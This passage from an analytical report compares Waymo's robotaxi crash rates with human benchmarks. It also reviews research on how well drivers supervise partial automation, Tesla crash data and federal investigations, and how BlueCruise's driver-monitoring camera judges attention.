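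The Austin result is not yet informative, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate there 48% lower than the human rate. The combined result is more robust. Its human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive most. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's mileage instead gives 3.84 per million, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, with an interval from 65% below to 3% above. There is no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than other cars, though people often complain that robotaxis brake unpredictably, and Waymo's cars may well provoke some of these crashes.

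### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own running comparison uses all 271.3 million of the company's driverless miles through June 2026. It follows the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which analyzed 56.7 million miles.

The company takes its crash data from its federal reports. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data do not include such vehicles either. It calculates the human rate from state records of passenger vehicles on the same types of road, and adjusts it to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also applies the underreporting correction of 1.47.

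| Outcome | Waymo per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, including 55 more with a serious injury or death.

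The underreporting correction is the most debatable step, because it uses a national estimate although the reporting habits of drivers and police vary between cities. Without it, the human injury rate falls to about 2.56, but Waymo's is still 74% lower. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82% lower rate for Waymo.

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and if they resemble the ones that IIHS coded, another driver ran into the Waymo in most of them. Better software can prevent only some crashes of that kind.

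### Why San Francisco looks so different

For San Francisco, IIHS reports 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both calculations are right, but the results differ because IIHS and Waymo count different things. Readers can use the published figures to explain most of the gap step by step.

| Calculation for San Francisco | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
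|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| IIHS, injury crashes only | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% lower |
| The same, with human injuries corrected for underreporting | 0.31 | 1.88 | 83% lower |
| Waymo's own injury figures | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Most of the gap disappears when both sides count injuries, probably because police in the San Francisco area record fewer minor crashes. In their records, 53% of the human-driven vehicles were in crashes with an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles, which has the same $1,000 threshold, and 29% in Phoenix, where the threshold is lower. San Franciscans are unlikely to have so few minor crashes. If the area had the same share as Los Angeles, its human rate would be about 2.9, and Waymo's would be 47% lower instead of 35%. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026)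 also suggests that inconsistent police reporting explains the weak San Francisco result.

The 35% figure is also uncertain because the official human mileage for the area jumped by 29% in 2024, the year Waymo drove 13.5 of its 16 million San Francisco miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the jump reflects an error or a change in state reporting. Comparing Waymo with human drivers year by year, using the official mileage, makes Waymo's rate only 27% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the 2023 human rate for 2024 as well makes it 43% lower.

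Correcting for underreporting raises the injury reduction from 76% to 83%. The last step in the table combines several changes. Waymo's injury rate more than doubles, from 0.31 to 0.67, partly because the company counts every alleged injury, including the complaints of pain that IIHS excluded. The human rate more than triples, and most of that increase must come from location. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo starts with the counties where it operates and gives the most weight to the dense districts its cars serve, where people crash more often.

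Waymo is right to adjust for location, since a taxi that works downtown should not be compared with suburban drivers. But the adjustment raises the human crash rate by a factor of more than three, which is a large change to base on a model. If that factor were double what it should be, the correct human rate would be about 3.4, and Waymo's cars would still have 80% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes is probably between 75% and 90%, while the reduction in minor crashes is poorly known.

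In the other cities, the adjustments do not favour Waymo. The IIHS data imply 82% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 78% fewer in Los Angeles, while Waymo reports reductions of 71% and 65%.

### Counting insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Researchers at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, the demands for payment that other people make after a crash. Their study, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), covered 25.3 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars.

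Liability claims measure fault more closely than crash counts do. When a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer. This may be why the reduction in property-damage claims is larger than the reduction IIHS found in police-reportable crashes. But claims have biases too. People may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour, and a company could settle small cases without involving an insurer. These biases have opposite effects, and neither seems large enough to produce a 90% reduction.

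### Testing the objections

Critics often point out that Waymo staff wrote most of this research. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), for example, has five authors, all Waymo employees. The IIHS study is the best answer to this criticism because its researchers coded the crashes themselves and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. However, the study is not fully independent, because two of its three authors co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees and the mileage data came from Waymo.

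To hide a crash rate equal to that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold or leave out more than two police-reportable crashes for every one it reported. Concealment does happen in this industry. NHTSA imposed a consent order on Cruise after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But hiding about 140 police-reportable crashes, most of them witnessed by another driver, would be far harder than giving an incomplete account of one.

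The subjective coding is a more serious weakness, because the choice of threshold has an enormous effect. The IIHS sample has 372 incidents with driverless Waymos:

| Incidents counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Judged reportable or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

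Comparing all 372 incidents with police records would be a mistake, because most people would not have reported most of them to the police. Waymo's crash rate would rise to match that of human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 (45%) of the 308 incidents they excluded.

Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the incidents they had judged reportable, 42% of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. These percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers counted, so their conclusion that the count is conservative is doubtful. If the same percentages apply to the driverless Waymos, about 83 of their incidents involved the police, and Waymo's rate is 59% below the human one instead of 68%.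 The 59% figure may still understate Waymo's advantage, because police might get involved in minor robotaxi incidents that they would ignore with ordinary cars.

Empty vehicles improve Waymo's injury record as well as its record on deaths. In the IIHS data, six of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people aboard. If the share had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would be 66% below the human rate on the same definition, instead of 75%. So empty seats explain a small part of the reduction. The airbag results also suggest this, since Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

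Per-mile crash rates also don't account for the extra miles that robotaxis drive empty. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every passenger mile. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it would have 64% fewer per passenger trip than a private car that drove straight there. That is still a large benefit, but only when the ride replaces a car trip. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey probably adds to the danger on the road.

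Leaving out freeways is fair because both studies also excluded them from the human data, but the results cannot be extended to freeway driving. Crash rates also don't count traffic violations that cause no collision, such as the school-bus violations.

A harder objection to answer is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, which makes it very easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough bound, if removing all the bad driving cut the human rate in half, Waymo would still have 37% fewer police-reportable crashes and 63% fewer injury crashes. This suggests that its cars crash less often than decent drivers as well as average ones, though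 they might not beat a benchmark of excellent drivers.

Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of deaths and serious injuries. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter that disputes the finding, notes that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case, which implies that the higher rate is based on three crashes. With a count of three, a ratio of 1.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the data are compatible with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, so differences between the cities could affect the result. Professional drivers are still a reasonable benchmark, because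 many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have ridden with one.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former NHTSA safety adviser, published the best-known academic critique in 2023, also using the federal crash reports. Scanlon and colleagues object that her study mixed driverless operation with driving under human supervision, and they say the same of an early Swiss Re study whose results favoured Waymo. The criticism is correct, but including supervised crashes and miles should normally make a fleet look better, because safety drivers prevent crashes. Mixing makes a fleet look worse only if the supervised crashes are included and the supervised miles are left out. The age of the data is a more important limit. By the end of 2023 Waymo had driven about 10 million driverless miles in the IIHS study areas, less than 4% of the total it reports today.

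The main finding for Waymo on city streets holds despite these objections. Reasonable people may calculate the exact reduction in crash rates differently, but for injury crashes it stays above 60% under every adjustment tried here.

### Fleets without a known mileage

This conclusion applies only to Waymo, the one company in the IIHS study with published mileage to match its crashes.

Of Cruise's 50 crashes in that study, 41 happened in driverless operation, before the company withdrew its cars in October 2023. Most happened in San Francisco. To match the human rate there of 2.40 crashes per million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 17 million driverless miles. Comparing that number with a reliable figure for its actual driverless mileage would show whether its crash rate was above or below the human rate.

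When mileage data are unavailable, an evaluator can use the number of crashes caused by other drivers as a crude substitute, on the theory that a car on the road twice as long gets hit twice as often. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes, and Waymo's in 10 of its 64. The ratio of these crashes to the remaining ones was 0.28 for Cruise and 0.19 for Waymo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method also fails if a fleet's unusual driving makes other drivers more likely to hit its cars, because those crashes would be counted as a sign of more time on the road.

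Every crash in the study that the reports clearly identify as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise, so practically all of Zoox's 10 crashes happened with a human supervisor on board. These crashes provide almost no evidence about Zoox's current driverless service.

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, six months after the IIHS study's data end, so the study includes no Tesla robotaxi crashes. The first cars had an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene, and an evaluator would have to separate those miles from any driven with nobody supervising. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a fleet with no such crash in its first 860,000 unsupervised miles would have shown a lower rate than theirs. For a fleet with several crashes, an evaluator would need more miles and readable crash narratives, but companies redact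 part of nearly every narrative they file and redact some completely.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage, divided by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want the agency to limit redactions and record whether a remote worker was advising the car or driving it. Three researchers read the narratives of 736 incidents one at a time, a method that will not keep up with fleets that double every year. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

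The federal order does not cover Chinese fleets when they drive in China. Pony.ai has 2,768 robotaxis, but the size of its fleet does not show how safe it is. If each car covers 100 miles a day, the fleet drives about 100 million miles a year. At American crash rates, three weeks of that driving could be enough to detect a 50% reduction in injury crashes. The comparison would need Pony.ai's injury crashes and miles for each city, and the injury crash rate of human drivers on the same streets, since a benchmark from Phoenix or San Francisco would be meaningless in Shenzhen.

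## Whether drivers can supervise partial automation

Waymo's crash record comes from cars with nobody at the wheel. In a car with partial automation, safety also depends on how well the driver supervises the system. People get worse at supervising the less often they have to step in, so improving the software can make the car more dangerous.

### Failures that the driver misses

The formula near the start of this report multiplied a system's unsupervised crash rate by the share of crashes that the supervisor fails to prevent. The same calculation works for failures that only the driver can keep from ending in a crash:

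unhandled failures per mile = f × m

Here *f* is the number of these failures per mile, and *m* is the share that the driver misses, either by doing nothing or by acting too late.

If the system fails once per 1,000 miles and the driver misses 0.1% of the failures, one failure per million miles goes unhandled. If an update cuts the failures to one per 10,000 miles but the driver relaxes and misses 2% of them, one failure per 500,000 miles goes unhandled. That is twice the earlier rate, even though the software is ten times as reliable. The update would help only if the driver missed less than 1% of the failures.

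The table continues this invented example:

| Miles between failures | Share the driver misses | Miles between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 333,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 1,700,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 10,000,000 |

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to intervene once a month with the first system, about once a year with the second and once in eight years with the third. The danger is greatest in the middle of the table, where the system is reliable enough that drivers become less attentive but still requires them to intervene. The car in the last row is the safest of the five, even though its driver no longer contributes anything.

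### Thirty minutes on a test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied how supervision fails in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, supervise a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes of nearly flawless automated driving, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a balloon car or a full garbage bag. The driver then had about 3 seconds and 60 metres to avoid hitting it. A driver who started braking at 7 m/s² within 1.7 seconds would have stopped in time. Drivers could also steer around the obstacle, because there was no other traffic.

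The first 30 drivers received only a short instruction to supervise the car. Their attention soon drifted, and every one of them looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least once. Eleven looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one person steered before it braked.

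For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. These drivers also received reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Nearly all of them were watching the road when the obstacle came into view, but more than a quarter still hit it.

| Preparation | Hands on the wheel | Drivers | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Optional | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training | Optional | 30 | 7 (23%) |
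| Classroom training | Required | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The classroom training had explained, with videos, that the car would not detect objects in the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half an hour of good driving by the car seems to have outweighed this training. Many of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act, and one pointed out that it had made no errors until then.

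Even a visible error did little to restore drivers' caution. Halfway through the drive in the 16-person experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers failed to steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

### Why a watching driver does nothing

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. After the drive, the drivers had also rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at that speed. About half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked.

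Because the drivers rated their trust after the event, some may have reported high trust to explain why they had just let a car hit something. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. They also describe an experiment whose results are consistent with the link but don't rely on ratings. When adaptive cruise control failed without warning behind a braking car, its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. The adaptive system's users were apparently waiting for their own car to respond while the car ahead grew larger in their view.

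An observer can't easily distinguish a driver who is waiting for the car to brake from one who is about to brake, because both have their eyes on the road. The NTSB found the same overreliance on automation in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes it investigated, though those drivers were also distracted.

Steering may itself help drivers stay ready. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, explains that drivers use their gaze to guide their hands when they steer, and that this link breaks down when the car steers. It cites an earlier experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering swerved more and came closer to a collision.

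Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to crashes in the Volvo experiment. With 30 drivers in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a 16-percentage-point drop in the share of drivers who crashed to a 29-point rise. The rule may matter more when the automated steering fails. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test in which a Level 2 system reached its limits in a curve. All 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane, and reaching for the wheel lengthened their reactions. Holding the wheel should save that time, but only for drivers who have already decided to steer.

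The 28% crash share comes from one sudden emergency in which the car did nothing, so it is not an estimate of *m* for ordinary driving. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. The drivers also knew they were in a study on a closed track, with test staff in the car, and may have assumed nobody would let them get hurt. Most failures on the road are probably slower and easier to notice. Still, the result rules out the assumption that an attentive, trained driver will nearly always step in.

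In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson found that drivers' earlier behavior partly predicted who would crash. Those who crashed tended to look at the road less during the half hour before the obstacle, to stare fixedly when they did look, or to respond slowly to reminders.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeover times far more often than missed failures. Takeover time starts when the car signals the driver to take over or a hazard appears, and ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average times, nearly all from driving simulators.

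The average time drivers took to take over varied widely between studies. It was 0.87 seconds in one study where they braked for a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another where they were given a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car used sound or vibration rather than only a visual message. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect.

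A long takeover time can mean that the driver had time to spare. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe found average takeover times of 1.1 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available and 3.0 seconds when they had 7. Some other reviewers judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and others that 10 seconds is adequate. The oncoming car in the left turn at the start of this report was 5 seconds away, which is less time than either estimate.

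Average takeover times are also a poor guide to safety, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*). Suppose drivers have 7 seconds to take over and need 3 seconds on average. If takeover times follow a typical right-skewed curve (a lognormal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 second, about 0.3% of drivers are too late. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds, 4.5% are too late, about 16 times as many. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so using a phone probably increases the number of very late takeovers by more than the increase in the average suggests.

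These results apply more directly to Level 3, where the system must ask for help, than to Level 2, where it may fail without any warning. Practice may also help drivers less on the road than in experiments, because takeovers can be minutes apart in an experiment but may be years apart in a reliable car.

### Takeovers on real roads

Supervising drivers do prevent some crashes. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with users of an early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. One driver grabbed the wheel when the car almost drove into a building. The same driver had correctly guessed that it would turn towards a woman waiting at a crosswalk. Another braked when the car accelerated towards a moving train. A third avoided an object in the road, but only because a passenger pointed it out.

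These accounts come from people who caught the failure, so they cannot show how many others missed it. But they fit the pattern from the test track. Drivers who expect the car to steer at a pedestrian have little trust in it, and the early software gave its users many reasons for distrust.

The largest set of recorded takeovers comes from Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, and about two-thirds of the takeovers were from factory-fitted systems. They then selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, leaving out takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

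In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, and applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car ahead was looming faster than it would have if the modelled human had been driving. Drivers seem to notice when the system brakes later than they would, and many respond.

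The danger often continues after the takeover. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the time to collision then fell below its lowest value in the previous five seconds. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A car that is closing on another will usually keep closing until the brakes take effect, so this doesn't mean that drivers made things worse. But a car closing at 10 m/s uses up 12 metres in 1.2 seconds, so it needs that much space ahead when the system switches off.

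Researchers cannot estimate *m* even from this large dataset, because it contains only takeovers. A driver who should have acted and didn't appears in it only if the system switched off. The cameras also faced the road, so researchers cannot tell where the drivers were looking. An estimate would require continuous recordings from inside and outside the car. Researchers would then have to find every moment when the driver should have stepped in, and the hardest to find would be missed failures that ended harmlessly.

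### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Drivers can be imperfect supervisors and still be safer with the system than without it. Partial automation is worth having if unhandled failures, plus any crashes that people cause while supervising, happen less often than crashes by people driving unaided. Americans have about one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles. The hypothetical system with an unhandled failure every 500,000 miles would be safer than that, even though the update had made it worse. It might not be safer than unaided driving on freeways, where people crash less often.

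There are good reasons to expect partial automation to improve safety. Adaptive cruise control keeps longer gaps and tailgates less than people do. Partial automation can also keep a dangerous situation from developing, whereas automatic emergency braking acts only at the last moment. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites a field study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' Super Cruise on than when driving themselves in similar conditions.

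Early insurance data also looked promising. In December 2019 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, concluded that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, though it called the evidence early and asked for more research (HLDI, 2019). By 2021 the institute no longer saw this effect. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce these claims further, and neither did BMW's system.

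Insurance claims include every parking-lot scrape, which could hide a benefit on freeways. Cicchino therefore used police-reported crashes from 17 states and looked only at the types that partial automation might prevent. She compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only the corresponding emergency feature, and *Convenience or safety system?* gives these differences:

| Type of crash | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
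|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something about these cars or their owners other than the system must explain at least part of this large apparent benefit, because the reductions are bigger on slow roads, where people rarely use the system and where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and the reduction in lane-departure crashes on freeways grew to 43% in the dark.

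The system can prevent crashes only while it is on, which supports Cicchino's doubts. She knew which cars had the system but not when drivers switched it on. If drivers used it for 20% of their freeway miles, and those miles were as risky as the rest, preventing every crash while it was on would reduce freeway crashes by only 20%. By the same reasoning, a 43% reduction on residential streets would require drivers to use it for at least 43% of their miles there.

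The same limit could also hide a benefit. If the system prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles, total crashes would fall by only 6%, which a study like this could easily miss. The BMW results, in which partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes, are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. So are the results of another study that Cicchino cites, which found no meaningful difference between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

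Cicchino's conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit is right for these vehicles, but they date from 2013 to 2019. Systems on sale now handle more roads and situations. They may prevent more crashes, or they may now be closer to the middle of the table above.

### Reading Tesla's crash figures

Tesla has presented its driver assistance as a safety improvement and publishes crash rates per mile to support this. Cicchino cites an analysis by Noah Goodall, who adjusted the company's figures for Autopilot, its older highway system, to reflect how much of the driving was on freeways. After this adjustment, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

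Crash rates vary greatly by road type. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US but had only 10% of the crashes, so other roads had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile. A system with no effect on safety would still have a crash rate 53% below the national average if 90% of the miles driven with it were on interstates.

FSD (Supervised), as Tesla now calls it, also drives on city streets, so this particular bias should be smaller than it was for Autopilot. Anyone comparing its crash rate with that of ordinary drivers has to deal with several others:

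| Difference | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Vehicle age | A new car has emergency braking, which many older cars lack; Rogues with it ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often |
| Driver | Owners of new cars differ from the average driver in age and income, and choose when to switch the system on |
| Crash definition | Serious crashes on one side and all reported crashes on the other are not comparable |
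| Timing | A crash can drop out of the count if the driver takes over just before impact |

How a crash is defined matters here as much as it did for Waymo. If a company counted only crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed, but used police-reported crashes for everyone else, it would look nearly four times safer than it was, based on the human rates given earlier.

If, as Wang and Zhou found, the most dangerous moment usually comes about a second after the system switches off, a company that counts only crashes with the system on at impact will attribute many of the system's failures to the driver. The 30-second window in the Standing General Order avoids this, but it also includes some crashes that the system did not contribute to.

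Comparing the same Teslas with the system on and off would remove the differences in vehicle and owner, but drivers may still switch it off when the road gets difficult. Tesla could avoid this problem by giving each major update to a random half of eligible cars for a few months and counting every serious crash in both halves, whether or not the system was on. Any difference would then be due to chance or to the update, including its effect on drivers' attention. Tesla's fleet of millions of cars is large enough for this experiment.

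### Federal investigations of Tesla's systems

Much of the public evidence about FSD comes from investigations because there is no reliable crash rate. In 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make sure drivers paid more attention while using Autopilot. NHTSA has since opened two large investigations of FSD. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that one covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns whether FSD fails to detect hazards or warn the driver when visibility is poor. In March 2026 the agency escalated it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The other investigation began in October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles and concerns traffic violations.

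Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, reports 58 incidents in the traffic-violation case, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. That is one incident per 50,000 vehicles, but it isn't a violation rate, because the count depends on who was recording, as it did with Waymo and the school buses in Austin. Few drivers report their own car for running a red light.

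NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes over the past decade, more than a dozen of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in partly redacted federal records, which they reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. These cases show that fatal crashes happen while people are supervising Tesla's systems, but not how often, or whether the same people would have crashed more or less without the systems. Tesla's total also can't be reliably compared with other manufacturers' totals, because the NTSB found that companies differ in how they learn about such crashes and that the federal data is probably incomplete.

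The poor-visibility investigation concerns the most worrying kind of failure, because fog affects the cameras and the driver at the same time. An evaluator who multiplies the average failure rate by the average share of failures that drivers miss will underestimate this danger. Suppose that in clear weather a system fails once per 10,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of failures. In fog, which makes up 1% of the miles, the system fails once per 100 miles and the driver misses 20% of failures. Multiplying the two averages gives 2.4 unhandled failures per million miles. The correct method, multiplying within each condition and then adding the results, gives 21, of which 20 happen in fog.

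### The crash in Katy, Texas

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight ahead where a residential street in Katy, Texas, requires a right turn, and crashed into a house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that he had been using the car's automated driving.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the impact. The NTSB mentions only the accelerator, though some headlines reported that a human had been steering. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

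If the preliminary findings hold, the software did not choose the speed that killed Avila. Human control can add risk as well as remove it, so the model needs another term:

crashes per mile = f × m + h

Here *h* is the rate of crashes that supervisors cause by intervening wrongly. For simplicity, every unhandled failure counts as a crash. Most people who argue for keeping a human in charge treat *h* as zero.

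Nobody has explained publicly why the driver pressed the pedal. People sometimes mistake one pedal for the other, and Victor and colleagues saw this in the Volvo experiment, when the driver who had slept through the emergency pressed the accelerator after being asked to brake. There is no evidence yet that this happened in Katy. People make the same mistake in cars without automation, so the crash would count against supervised driving only if using FSD made the mistake more likely, for example because the driver's feet had been away from the pedals, and a single crash cannot show whether FSD had that effect.

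Removing the override would create a different danger, because drivers need it to cancel false braking. In the simulator study with the failure on a curve, the researchers also made the car brake for no reason, which drivers could override by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so, although half of the group had read instructions like those in a real manual. Instead of removing the override, a car could limit its acceleration when the driver floors the pedal on a street that is about to end. The driver could still cancel false braking but could not accelerate to 70 mph in front of a house.

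## Testing systems that monitor the driver

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and issues alerts when the driver seems inattentive. It is meant to lower *m*, the share of failures that the driver misses, but it can measure only narrow signs of attention, such as where the eyes point or whether a hand is turning the wheel. In two fatal crashes in 2024, those measurements looked normal until impact.

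### How the software decides that a driver is distracted

Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, and the NTSB report on them describes how its monitoring system works. A camera on the steering column films the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel or the central touchscreen. It counts the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windshield. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield, so the software may assign a glance near the edge of a zone to the wrong one.

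A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windshield. After 5 seconds the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, the chime comes 3 seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. In these cars, a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer.

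The older method uses a sensor to measure turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise uses this sensor alongside the camera and gives the first warning after 15 seconds without torque. Torque is evidence of a hand on the wheel, but not of where the driver is looking, and the sensor may miss a light touch. On the drive that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for 25 seconds of that time.

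Neither method can detect a driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness either. A separate Ford feature uses a person's steering to check for drowsiness, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

### One second in five

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station, and neither he nor the car braked or steered.

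In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the touchscreen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second. The software still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because it had no rule for adding up short glances.

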